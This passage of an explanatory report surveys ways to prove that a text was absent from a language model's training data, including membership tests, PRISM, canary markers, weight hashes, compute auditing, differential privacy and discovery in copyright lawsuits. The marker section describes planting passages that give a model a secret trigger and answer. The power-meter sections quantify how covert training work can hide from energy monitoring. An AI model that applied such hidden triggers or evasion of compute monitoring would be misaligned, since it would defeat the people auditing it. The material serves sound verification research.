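A negative result could therefore be very informative for maths exam problems, but it would be almost useless for ordinary text. Repetition doesn't explain the difference, since the web pages occurred more often in the training data than the maths problems. Larger models were easier to test, though the improvement slowed as they grew. The average score across tests rose from 0.56 for the model with 1 billion weights to 0.60 at 13 billion and 0.61 at 32 billion.

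Novels seem to be among the hard cases. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, took sentences from the middle of six classic novels and counted their exact copies in Olmo 2's main training data. A simple test based on prediction error, run on the smallest model, scored 0.66 on sentences with fewer than 10 copies and 0.57 on those with 100 to 999, so the sentences with more copies were not easier to detect. The test scored 0.83 on famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, but there were only 12 of them.

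*Hubble* points to two more reasons for low power. A passage leaves a weaker trace when the rest of the training data is larger, and a model can forget a passage that appears early in training and never again.

The verifier could average the results over a novel's hundreds of passages. Averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't help if this author's prose is easy for the model to predict. Nik Khah ran the same sentences through two model families whose training data contained them different numbers of times. Within each book, the number of copies explained less than 1% of the variation in the difference between the two models' prediction errors. The differences between whole books were much larger and probably reflected which authors' prose was easier for each family to predict.

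### How PRISM tests for absence

PRISM, the test for absence that Shetty and colleagues propose, compares three models:

- The target is the model under investigation.
- The reference is an open model that the verifier knows was not trained on the dataset, for example because it is older than the dataset.
- The distilled reference is a copy of the reference that the verifier trains on the dataset while also making it imitate the target's predictions. It stands in for the target as it would be if the developer had used the dataset.

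PRISM first gives every document a surprise score from each model. For each token $x_t$ it computes

$$z_t = \frac{\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gave the token after reading the text before it, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and spread of the log probabilities that the model expected at that point. The document's score is the average of $z_t$ over its most surprising tokens.

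PRISM then ranks the documents by score. Two models that have never processed them should mostly agree on which are hardest to predict. Training on the documents disturbs this order, because the hard ones become easier. The test statistic is

$$\Delta = \rho(\text{reference}, \text{target}) - \rho(\text{distilled reference}, \text{target})$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation, which is 1 when two models put the documents in the same order. If the target ranks them more like the clean reference, $\Delta$ is positive, which points to absence.

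To check that a positive $\Delta$ doesn't depend on a few odd documents, PRISM uses a bootstrap. It draws a new collection of the same size at random from the original documents, allowing repeats, and recalculates $\Delta$. It does this 10,000 times. The p-value is essentially the share of draws in which $\Delta$ was zero or negative. PRISM reports absence if the p-value is below 0.05. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

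Shetty and colleagues started with a 410-million-weight version of Pythia, a family of open research models. They trained it on 6 billion more tokens, including half of each of eight datasets it had not been trained on before. The table gives the p-values for the original model and, for the further-trained model, the p-values for both the halves used in training and the halves left out.

| Dataset | Original model | Further-trained model, half used | Further-trained model, half held out |
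|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (medical papers) | 0.0001 | 1.000 | 0.84 |
| Hacker News (forum posts) | 0.0001 | 0.354 | 0.01 |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 0.0001 | 0.113 | 0.0001 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 0.0001 | 0.302 | 0.02 |
| Ubuntu (chat logs) | 0.0001 | 0.162 | 0.0001 |
| FreeLaw (legal texts) | 0.0001 | 0.982 | 0.0001 |
| Enron (emails) | 0.0002 | 0.128 | 0.0001 |
| Reddit (forum posts) | 0.0001 | 0.817 | 0.03 |

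PRISM correctly reported absence every time for the original model and three larger Pythia models. It never reported absence for a half that the researchers had used in training. The held-out halves are a useful control, because 6 billion tokens of extra training might have changed the rankings even without the dataset. PRISM correctly reported absence for seven of these halves and was inconclusive on PubMed, perhaps because training on half of the medical papers changed how the model ranked the rest.

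For comparison, Shetty and colleagues also ran LLM Dataset Inference, an existing test for the presence of whole datasets in training data. They tried it on five datasets that had been used in training, and it detected only two. A developer that cited the negative results as proof of absence would have been wrong about the other three.

### How PRISM can wrongly report absence

PRISM's results depend heavily on the choice of reference model. In the table, the reference for most datasets was a Pythia model with 1 billion weights. Shetty and colleagues repeated the test on four of the datasets that had been used in training, with the smaller Pythia-160m as the reference. PRISM wrongly reported absence for three of them: Hacker News (p = 0.017), ArXiv (0.012) and Common Crawl (0.0004). With the even smaller Pythia-70m, it was wrong on the same three.

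They conclude that the reference needs enough capacity. But a verifier testing a commercial model can't check whether its reference is good enough without already knowing whether the model was trained on the corpus. In these experiments, the Pythia reference that worked was larger than the target, and the two that failed were smaller. If that pattern holds, testing a leading commercial model would take an even larger clean open model, which may not exist. PRISM did pass three larger Pythia models in the study using a smaller reference, but this doesn't show that a smaller reference can detect exposure, because none of those models had been trained on the datasets.

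Even with the good reference, $\Delta$ was slightly positive for five of the eight used halves, which wrongly suggests that they were not used. On ArXiv, the further-trained model had a correlation of 0.447 with the reference and 0.393 with the distilled reference. PRISM avoided reporting absence only because this difference was too small to be significant with 500 documents. If the difference had stayed the same with about twice as many documents, PRISM would have wrongly reported absence.

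Shetty and colleagues also used a case where they knew the answer to choose one setting, which controls how strongly the distilled reference imitates the target. Too little imitation leads to false reports of absence. They tried several values on a ninth dataset, Wikipedia, with the same further-trained model. All the evidence that PRISM recognizes exposure therefore comes from one model with 410 million weights, which processed the datasets during a short extra round of training. Nobody knows whether the setting suits a model 170 times larger that processed a novel once, trillions of tokens before the end of its training.

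The novel in the running example would at least be long enough for PRISM, whose results were stable down to about 150 documents. Cut into passages of 300 tokens, the novel would give about 430. But the test assumes that the developer used either the whole dataset or none of it, so it can't handle a case where the developer used only a few chapters. The verifier also needs the target model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, which only some commercial services provide.

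### Whether these tests have a valid error rate

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object to any use of membership tests as evidence. A novelist who accuses a developer of training on her novel needs to show that the test rarely gives false positives. To do that, she has to know how often the test would flag her novel if the developer had left it out. The direct way to find out is to train many copies of the model without the novel and run the test on each. But she doesn't have the rest of the training data, and she couldn't afford to train even one copy.

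Researchers have tried comparing the text with others that the developer can't have used, such as texts published after training ended. But these later texts differ in topic and style, which may affect the test's results. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching their used and unused texts, the scores of individual tests moved by as much as 0.42, some up and some down.

Comparing the published book with unpublished drafts can mislead, because publishing a book changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list, and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but on none of the books, would still assign a higher probability to a page about Harry Potter than to the same page about Leo Osborne. Comparing the text with a slightly edited copy has a similar problem. When Nik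 Khah replaced one word in each sentence with a near-synonym, the model rated the original as more likely in more than 90% of pairs. This tendency was about as strong for sentences with one copy in the training data as for those with a hundred, so it came from the author's choice of words, not memorization.

I think the objection also applies in reverse to absence tests, where the harmful error is clearing a model that was trained on the novel. Measuring how often this happens would require many copies of the model trained *with* the novel, which would also be too expensive. The distilled reference in PRISM is a less expensive substitute for one such copy. PRISM's bootstrap varies only the documents, not the training run, so a p-value of 0.0001 doesn't mean that only one exposed model in 10,000 would pass. With the Pythia-160m reference, PRISM gave a p-value of 0.0004 for web pages that the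 model had been trained on.

The power of an absence test also depends on how a developer could have used the novel, whether once or fifty times, early or late in training, intact or reworded. A valid error rate would have to cover the case that is hardest to detect, and a dishonest developer can choose that case.

### Planting a random marker

An author who plans ahead can get a valid false alarm rate by planting a random marker, often called a canary, before she publishes. A news site, for example, could draw a nine-digit number at random for each article and hide it in the page's code. Later it measures how surprising the model finds the true number and compares this with the other numbers it could have drawn. If there are $N$ possible numbers and the model was not trained on the article, then

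$$P(\text{the true number is among the } k \text{ least surprising}) \le \frac{k}{N}$$

Any model has at most $k$ numbers in its top $k$, however its developer trained it, and the site drew its number without regard to the model. Because the randomness comes from the draw, the test requires no retraining. The guarantee fails only if the number influenced other training data, for example because people quoted it, so the marker should be something that no reader would repeat. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes a practical test based on this principle, which marks text by adding random strings or by replacing characters with lookalikes from other alphabets.

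This error rate protects the developer from false accusations. It doesn't show what a missing signal means. For that, the verifier needs the marker's power and two other probabilities: $q$, that a developer using the text would have used a marked copy, and $r$, that the marker would have survived data cleaning. The chance of finding no signal even though the developer used the text is

$$qr(1-\beta) + (1-qr)(1-\alpha)$$

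Suppose a test detects the marker 99% of the time when the model was trained on it and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If every copy of the corpus has the marker and no filter removes it, a negative result lowers the probability that the model was trained on the corpus from 50% to about 1%. If only 80% of copies have the marker and filtering removes it from half of those, the same result lowers the probability only to about 38%.

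For a novel, $q$ may be close to zero, because a pirate library may have scanned the printed book, and a scan doesn't include code hidden on the author's website.

The other probability, $r$, depends on the kind of marker. A marker usually needs repetition to work, but developers routinely delete repeated passages. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that a standard filter for exact duplicates removed about half the copies of a repeated 100-token passage. It missed random ten-character strings because they were too short. But a filter for text that is both frequent and unusually surprising could easily detect both kinds. The developer can delete either kind of marker and still train on the article around it, and an honest developer may do this without knowing that the marker exists.

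Some markers are harder to remove. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes changing four tokens in every 100 from one copy to the next, which makes deduplication very unlikely to remove the marker and lowers the test's score only from 0.90 to 0.87. Cui and colleagues invented a dish, the Heritage Pie, gave it a country of origin and ingredients drawn from lists, and described it in different words each time. These descriptions passed every filter they tried. The verifier also doesn't need access to probabilities, and can instead ask the model where the pie comes from. A novelist could similarly use a detail too small for reviewers to mention, such as a minor character's birthplace, and it would survive scanning.

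The marker can also be spread through the whole text. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) proposes having a program reword the text before publication so that it carries a hidden statistical pattern, which a filter can't cut out while keeping the text. This may suit exam questions, but few novelists would let a program reword their books.

### How often markers work

In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues hid invented sentences in books and had a model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens that included them. In *Winter Soldier* (2026), Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues created passages that teach a model to give a secret answer to a secret prompt, although neither the prompt nor the answer appears in the training data. The table compares these experiments with others.

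| Experiment | Weights in the model | Amount of marked text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeus and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 100 copies per book | No better than guessing |
| Meeus and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 1,000 copies per book, 100 tokens each | Score of 0.75 |
| Wei and colleagues | 176 billion | At least 90 copies of a random-looking code | Reliable detection |
| Cui and colleagues | 160 million | 256 documents in 100 million tokens | Statistically significant |
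| Bouaziz and colleagues | 135 million | 0.003% of tokens | 20% of secret tokens among the model's top 20 guesses |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | 360 million | 0.003% of tokens | 80% |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 0.003% of tokens | 100% |

Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a score of 0.75 means a power of about 24%. Finding no signal would then lower a 50% suspicion only to 44%, even though the 1,000 copies total 100,000 tokens, more than three quarters of the length of the novel in the running example.

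Markers are generally easier to detect in larger models and harder to detect when the training set is larger. Wei and colleagues found that they stay strong if the model grows along with the data. Later training doesn't necessarily erase them. Cui and colleagues gave a model with 7 billion weights extra training that included 1,000 planted documents about the pie, and the signal was almost as strong after they then trained the model to answer questions.

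It is less clear how much marked text a leading model would need. Bouaziz and colleagues suspect that the total amount matters more than its share of the training data. For their largest model, 0.003% of the training data was about 300,000 tokens. If they are right, a similar amount might be enough for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the share matters more, that model would need 450 million. A large newspaper could perhaps plant that much across its website, but even 300,000 tokens is more than twice the length of the novel.

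A newspaper could also measure the test's power directly. Suppose it has put markers throughout its archive and licensed a random half to the developer. If the markers from the licensed half show up clearly in the model and those from the other half don't, that is good evidence that the developer left the other half out of training. The developer could still defeat the comparison by removing the markers from only the unlicensed articles before training on them.

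## Bounding what could have entered unseen

When the training record has gaps and tests of the finished model prove little, a verifier may still be able to narrow down what unrecorded data the developer could have used. The verifier may know when the developer fixed the weights, who held copies of the corpus, or how much computing power was available. Some training methods also limit how much any one text can change the model.

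### Weights older than the corpus

A model cannot have been trained on a book written after its weights were finished. Suppose a developer hashes its finished weights and publishes the hash in March, in a newspaper or another place where nobody can backdate it. A novelist starts a new book in April. If her lawyer hashes the model's weights in December and gets the same hash, the weights have not changed since March, so the model was never trained on the book.

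This is a full proof of absence that consists of a 32-byte hash and two dates and needs no training record. It covers every data path and every ancestor model, because everything that shaped the weights had already happened by March.

The date of the corpus is usually harder to establish than the date of the weights. A novel published in June may contain a chapter that a magazine printed two years earlier, and a patient's new record may repeat paragraphs from an old one. The proof covers only text that first appeared after the hash. The verifier also has to know that the model in use is the one the developer hashed. Anyone can check this if the weights are public, but if the model runs only on the developer's servers, the verifier needs attestation or has to take the developer's word.

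Without a published hash, the release date can serve the same purpose. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this date a strict upper bound on what a model can know, apart from later changes to its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation.

The "knowledge cutoff" that developers state is much weaker evidence. It warns users that answers about later events may be unreliable, but it isn't intended to guarantee that the model has no later data. It may cover only the main training run and leave out human preference data collected afterwards. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a GPT-4o model from August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it for the date Presidents Biden and Xi met in 2023, it identified no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it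 gave the correct date, 15 November. They add that it might have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

A verifier can't reliably work out the date from the model's knowledge either, because a model that knows nothing about last spring's news may still have been trained on a novel from last spring. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) compared how well models predict different versions of the same documents, and found that the effective cutoff often differs sharply from the stated one and varies between sources. One reason is that new web crawls contain many old pages. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cutoffs in some models, possibly one for each stage of training.

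Later fine-tuning produces new weights with a new hash, so the fine-tuned model needs a new cutoff date for its training data. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the main training data of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra runs to September 2025, but the data for its later training runs to May 2026. The first date alone therefore can't rule out training on a novel published that winter.

A developer can narrow down when a corpus could have entered training by publishing a hash of the weights after every stage. If the weights from the main run are older than the novel, only the later rounds could have used it. The developer then has to show that those rounds started from the hashed weights, and account only for the data used in them. In the running example, a fine-tuning round of a billion tokens is 15,000 times smaller than the main run, so a verifier might have enough compute to replay all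 of it.

### A corpus that never left its owner

A verifier can also start from the corpus. If no copy of a text ever left its owner's control, no developer can have trained on it, even if the developer's logs are incomplete. The owner then has to supply the proof, which can be much easier than accounting for 15 trillion tokens, because the evidence may be a few hundred files on one machine and a log of everyone who opened them.

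Researchers rely on this argument when they keep their exam questions secret, but it may no longer hold once they use the questions. Testing a model that runs on the developer's servers gives the developer a copy. The first result is still sound, because the developer had fixed the weights before receiving the questions, but the developer's next model may have trained on them. The developer may promise not to keep the questions, and may well be honest, but the claim that the next model never trained on them then depends on that promise. Researchers can avoid the problem by running models with public weights on their own machines, or by using an attested program that hides the questions from the developer.

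Mathematics competitions provide evidence from both the dates of their problems and the organisers' custody of them before the event. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held that year. If a model's weights were fixed before the problems were written, the dates alone prove that it never trained on them. If the weights were fixed between the writing and the competition, the proof depends on how well the organisers kept the problems secret. Neither argument covers models finished after the competition, when the problems were public.

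The claim that nobody leaked a text is also a claim of absence, and it gets weaker with every person who has access. If 50 people can open the file, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking a copy, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. The chance that a leaked copy reached a training dataset is lower, because most never would. A canary in the file might reveal a leak, but failing to find the canary elsewhere doesn't prove that nobody leaked the file.

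Custody also protects only a particular text. Someone else may independently write the same exam question or make the same laboratory discovery, and a developer could train on that version. A biosecurity official may care more about this possibility than about whether the original leaked.

A laboratory with unpublished results can make a strong custody argument. A hospital can make one if it can account for the copies it sent to insurers and other clinics. For a novelist, the argument usually holds only until publication day, or until an earlier date if her publisher sends out review copies.

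### Counting the computation

Training takes computing power, which leaves physical traces such as electricity use. If a verifier knows how much computation the developer's machines performed and how much the declared training needed, the difference puts an upper limit on how much undeclared text the developer could have trained on.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also use the estimate of six operations per weight per token. For the novel in the running example, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 130,000, or about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. An NVIDIA H100 has a theoretical peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, which the Commission assumes in its examples, one H100 would need just under two minutes, and a cluster of 16,384 about seven milliseconds.

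Training on the novel would take nine billionths of the run's computation, so no realistic audit of computation can exclude it. A corpus of 100 billion tokens would take 0.7% of the run, or about an hour and a half out of nine days on the same cluster. A careful audit might detect that if its errors were smaller than 0.7%.

Current rules require far less precision than this. The European Commission accepts any estimate of training computation accurate to within 30%, which in the running example leaves room for 4.5 trillion tokens, or 35 million novels. It also lets developers exclude the computation used to train a teacher model. Ansari adds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures.

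Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three ways for outside inspectors to do better:

- They can count the hours that the chips were active, and subtract the hours that the declared work should have taken.
- They can estimate the number of operations from physical measurements such as power.
- They can check whether the power use in each hour has the pattern that the declared work should produce.

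The first method requires an estimate of how efficiently the developer used its chips. Training commonly reaches about half of the chips' theoretical peak. If the inspectors assume 50% and the developer secretly achieves 51%, it gains enough time to train on another 300 billion tokens. Training speed also varies during a run. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama 3 training sped up and slowed down by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

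The second method has to account for repeated work. Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations for which the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. A developer that falsely declared this much repetition could use the extra operations for hidden training half as large as the declared run.

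### How much a power meter can exclude

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation a perfect power meter would miss. The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation isn't fixed. It depends on the number format and even on the numbers themselves, since multiplying zeros takes less energy. An operator can therefore do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on something else. As a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format, the hidden work is at most

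$$\beta = \min\left(h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}} + b,\;\; (1-h)\,\gamma\right)$$

The first term is the limit set by energy. Here $h$ is the share of capacity the declared work uses, $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the most and least energy a declared operation can take, $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the least energy a hidden operation can take, and $b$ allows for uncertainty about the machine's idle power. The second term is the limit set by time, where $\gamma$ is how much faster the hidden work's number format runs.

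On an NVIDIA A100, declared 16-bit operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule each, and hidden 8-bit operations used as little as 0.51. The most hidden work can go undetected when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. The energy term is then 0.90 + 0.26 = 1.16. The time term is also 1.16, because 58% of capacity is left and 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full 16-bit capacity.

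The limit falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row of the table includes the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't exclude, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy that the declared work takes, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden operations take as much energy as those measured in a real language model | 7.1% |
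| The chip was never cold during the period | 5.9% |
| A trusted channel reports idle power directly | 3.0% |

Even the last figure is too high to rule out a corpus of 100 billion tokens. If training uses half of the machine's capacity, 3% of capacity could be as much as 6% of the run, or 900 billion tokens. The lower rows also depend on knowing the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can currently measure from outside. Without that measurement, rerunning the declared work hardly lowers the limit, which stays at about 100%.

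These are upper limits, so a real cheat might hide less. In an actual attack, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used. But they tested only one type of GPU and read its power from the chip's own counter. A meter on a data centre's electricity supply would also include the power used for cooling and power conversion. Nobody has yet worked out the limit for many machines together.

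Power meters are better at showing that training is happening at all. Large training runs alternate between computing and communicating about once a second, which produces a regular pattern in power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre whose operator had declared that it only ran finished models. Their method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no effort to hide, with 1% false alarms. This could help a verifier find a large undeclared run, but it can't show which text a declared run used.

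A counter built into the chips could be far more exact. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes processors that attach a receipt to every intermediate result, so that a verifier could add up all the operations that produced a set of weights, starting from random initialization. Ansari found no working prototypes of such metering, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use.

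Even a perfect count of operations would miss a developer that trains on the novel in place of 130,000 declared tokens, because the total would be the same. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work took place, which a verifier would have to establish separately, for example with a replay check. The developer could also do the extra training in another building and copy the result into a checkpoint. Or it could train a small teacher model on the corpus, since a model with one billion weights needs only a seventieth of the computation per token.

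### Limiting influence with differential privacy

Differential privacy, the method behind VaultGemma, limits influence rather than exposure. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record, let $M$ be the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and let $S$ be any set of models that it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such choice,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

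as Ge and colleagues write it. If $\varepsilon$ is small, adding or removing one record hardly changes which model comes out. $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. To achieve this, the training program makes two changes to every step. It shrinks any example's contribution to the update that exceeds a fixed size, then adds random noise to the total, large enough to mask a contribution of that size.

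Google's VaultGemma has 1 billion weights and was trained on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. Its differential privacy guarantee covers individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, with $\varepsilon$ at most 2 and $\delta$ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, including any one sequence could make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, plus $\delta$. *VaultGemma* reports 100,000 training steps of about 518,000 sequences each, which implies that training still processed each sequence about four times on average.

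The guarantee also limits what a test of the finished model can reveal. A membership test with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect a single sequence that was in the training data at most 7.4 × 5%, or 37%, of the time. Even at that limit, a negative result would only lower the probability that the sequence was used from 50% to 40%. Stronger protection of this kind therefore makes it harder to show from the model alone that a text was absent.

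For a novel, the guarantee means nothing in practice. The 130,000 tokens fill 127 sequences. Removing one sequence can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of $e^2$, removing a second can change it by another $e^2$, and so on. By this simple rule, known as group privacy, the limit for the whole book is

$$127 \times 2 = 254$$

and $e^{254}$ is about 10¹¹⁰. The allowance $\delta$ grows as well, and passes 1 after about a dozen sequences. From then on the inequality holds for any training procedure at all. More careful accounting would give a lower figure, but probably still far too high to reassure a novelist.

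A novel's actual influence may be small anyway. Google gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, checked whether it produced the next 50, allowing for small differences, and found no memorized text. But this result is not part of the mathematical guarantee.

The guarantee does help with a short personal record that appears once. A leaked medical note of 200 tokens would normally fit in one sequence, and according to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, though it can learn one that occurs in many. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately, so seven copies of the note would raise the limit to 14, which allows a factor of about 1.2 million.

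A developer can choose a larger unit, such as a whole book or everything from one person, and an $\varepsilon$ of 2 would then cover all of it. *VaultGemma* recommends protection per user where the data clearly maps to users. But the program would have to hide a much larger contribution, and the existing guarantee already reduces performance. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11%, compared with 40% for an ordinary Google model of the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared the factual accuracy of the same two models' writing about AI, and VaultGemma scored 43% to the ordinary model's 52%.

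This drawback gives a developer a reason to add less noise than it declares. Ge and colleagues cite a report that part of Apple's system for private data collection was running with differential privacy switched off. A verifier therefore needs evidence that the program added the declared noise at every step. The guarantee also covers only text that reaches the weights through those noisy steps. It doesn't cover a direct edit to a checkpoint or a later round of ordinary fine-tuning. Google also built VaultGemma's tokenizer without differential privacy. Before applying the guarantee to text that may have entered unobserved, the verifier has to show that any such text would have passed through the noisy steps.

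### What each method can exclude

The table uses the running example of 15 trillion tokens. The computation column assumes that the developer added the corpus to its declared data without removing anything, and the last column assumes VaultGemma's guarantee.

| Corpus | Share of the run | Weights hashed earlier | Custody | Computation | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient's note, 200 tokens | 1 in 75 billion | Excludes a note written later | Excludes it if the hospital can account for every copy | Can't exclude it | Limits its influence if it appears once |
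| One novel, 130,000 tokens | 9 in a billion | Excludes a novel written later | Excludes it only before any copy goes out | Can't exclude it | No useful limit |
| Pirate library of 200,000 novels, 26 billion tokens | 0.2% | Excludes only the books written later | Can't exclude it | Can't exclude it | No useful limit |
| A company's private archive, 100 billion tokens | 0.7% | Excludes only the documents written later | Excludes it if the company can account for every copy | Can't exclude it at the precision measured so far | No useful limit |
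| Web pages, 3 trillion tokens | 20% | Excludes only the pages written later | Can't exclude them | Might exclude them, if the strictest limits for one GPU held for a whole data centre | No useful limit |

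## Sworn statements, inspections and certificates

A novelist who asks a developer today whether it trained on her book will usually get someone's assurance, and perhaps a chance to search the data if she sues. She will not get a replay check or a power reading.

| Form of assurance | Who checks | What they see | What they can't see | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court inspection | The other side's lawyers and experts | The files that the developer hands over | Files that the developer lost, deleted or never identified | Court sanctions, and damages if the author wins |
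| Company statement | Nobody, unless an opponent challenges it in court | The wording | The data behind it | Perjury for a deliberate lie under oath, otherwise perhaps a claim for fraud |
| Certificate | A private certifier | Written answers about sources and licences | The training run | Loss of the certificate |
| Signed claim | Anyone with the right software | Who signed, and for which file | Whether the content is true | Whatever the signer's contracts provide |

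### Searching training data for a lawsuit

*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than 100 pending lawsuits alleging copyright infringement by generative AI, most of them about training. In those cases the developers concede that their training data contains copies, and argue that US law permits the copying as fair use. Courts have therefore rarely had to decide whether a work was absent from the data. But the plaintiffs' lawyers still search the data for their clients' works, and their experience shows how much an outsider can learn this way.

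OpenAI agreed to one of the first inspection procedures in September 2024, in a suit by a group of authors. Reviewers had to visit its San Francisco office, sign a non-disclosure agreement and use a computer with no network connection, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). They could take notes but not copy training data into them. Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (2025) explains that litigants in other cases have borrowed this procedure and that most such procedures resemble the way lawyers inspect secret source code.

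The experts could search for exact sentences on a single disconnected computer. But in the running example, a search by meaning would take ten years on a machine with one GPU, so they would depend on the developer for hardware.

The New York Times and other newspapers searched OpenAI's data on two virtual machines the company provided. Their lawyers and experts spent over 150 hours searching in November 2024, Austin (2024) reported for eDiscovery Today. A person reading for 150 hours would cover about 3 million tokens, one five-millionth of the data in the running example, so what an inspection finds depends almost entirely on the search software.

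On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines, according to a letter from the newspapers' lawyers quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or file names. The lawyers said that without these they could not tell where OpenAI had used the articles to build its models. OpenAI denied that any evidence was lost. *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (Mealey's, 2024) describes the dispute over whether the company had deleted the material or only reformatted it, leaving the newspapers able to rerun their searches.

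Even a perfect search covers only the files the developer produces. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce* (2025) recounts that in early 2025 the authors needed a court order to get all of one dataset, English Colang. The court also let OpenAI keep the dataset's size secret, so an author outside the case can't judge how much the experts had to search. These procedures also don't tie the files to the weights, so the experts have to accept the developer's account of which files trained which model, or find internal documents that contradict it.

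### Two datasets that OpenAI deleted

Inspectors face a harder problem when training data has been deleted. *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026), written by the federal judge in charge of the combined lawsuits against OpenAI, describes such a case. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a large pirate library. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, and used these to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022, before anyone had sued. The authors' lawyers write in *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) that OpenAI says it has never deleted any other training dataset.

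In March 2024 OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company had deleted the datasets because it no longer used them. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew that explanation and said that the reasons were confidential legal advice. It sent one of its own lawyers, Michael Trinh, to testify. A witness sent by a company testifies to what the company knows, and may have learned it only from colleagues. Trinh named people involved in the decision but, on instructions from OpenAI's outside lawyers, did not give the reasons for it.

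A junior judge ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). She later ordered it to hand over its 2022 communications with lawyers about the deletion too. Stein reversed the second order in February 2026. He also agreed with her that the authors had not shown probable cause to believe the legal discussions served to further or conceal a crime.

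The novelist needs to know what was in the files OpenAI deleted. OpenAI eventually recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, who say these versions are incomplete. If her novel isn't in the recovered files, it may still have been in a missing part. The case was still undecided in autumn 2026, when the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, filed a brief opposing the defendants' requests for a ruling without a trial.

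### What Anthropic stated about pirated books

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic "represents" that the training data of its "commercially released large language models" included nothing from either library's dataset. *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), by Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, says that Anthropic "certifies" this, which suggests that somebody checked, but the clause itself cites no evidence and describes no search.

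The statement is also narrower than it appears. Three months earlier, the US District Court for the Northern District of California had described in its *Order on Fair Use* (2025) how Anthropic used parts of both libraries to train language models. The two accounts can both be true if Anthropic never sold those models. But the statement doesn't rule out using an unreleased model to write or grade training data for a released one. It also doesn't mention Books3, which Anthropic also downloaded and used in training.

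Anthropic's statement also concerns particular files, not the books in them. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, including every book at issue in the case, so a released model could have been trained on the same novels from those scans. Researchers later extracted *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but this doesn't contradict the statement, because the text could have come from a source other than those files.

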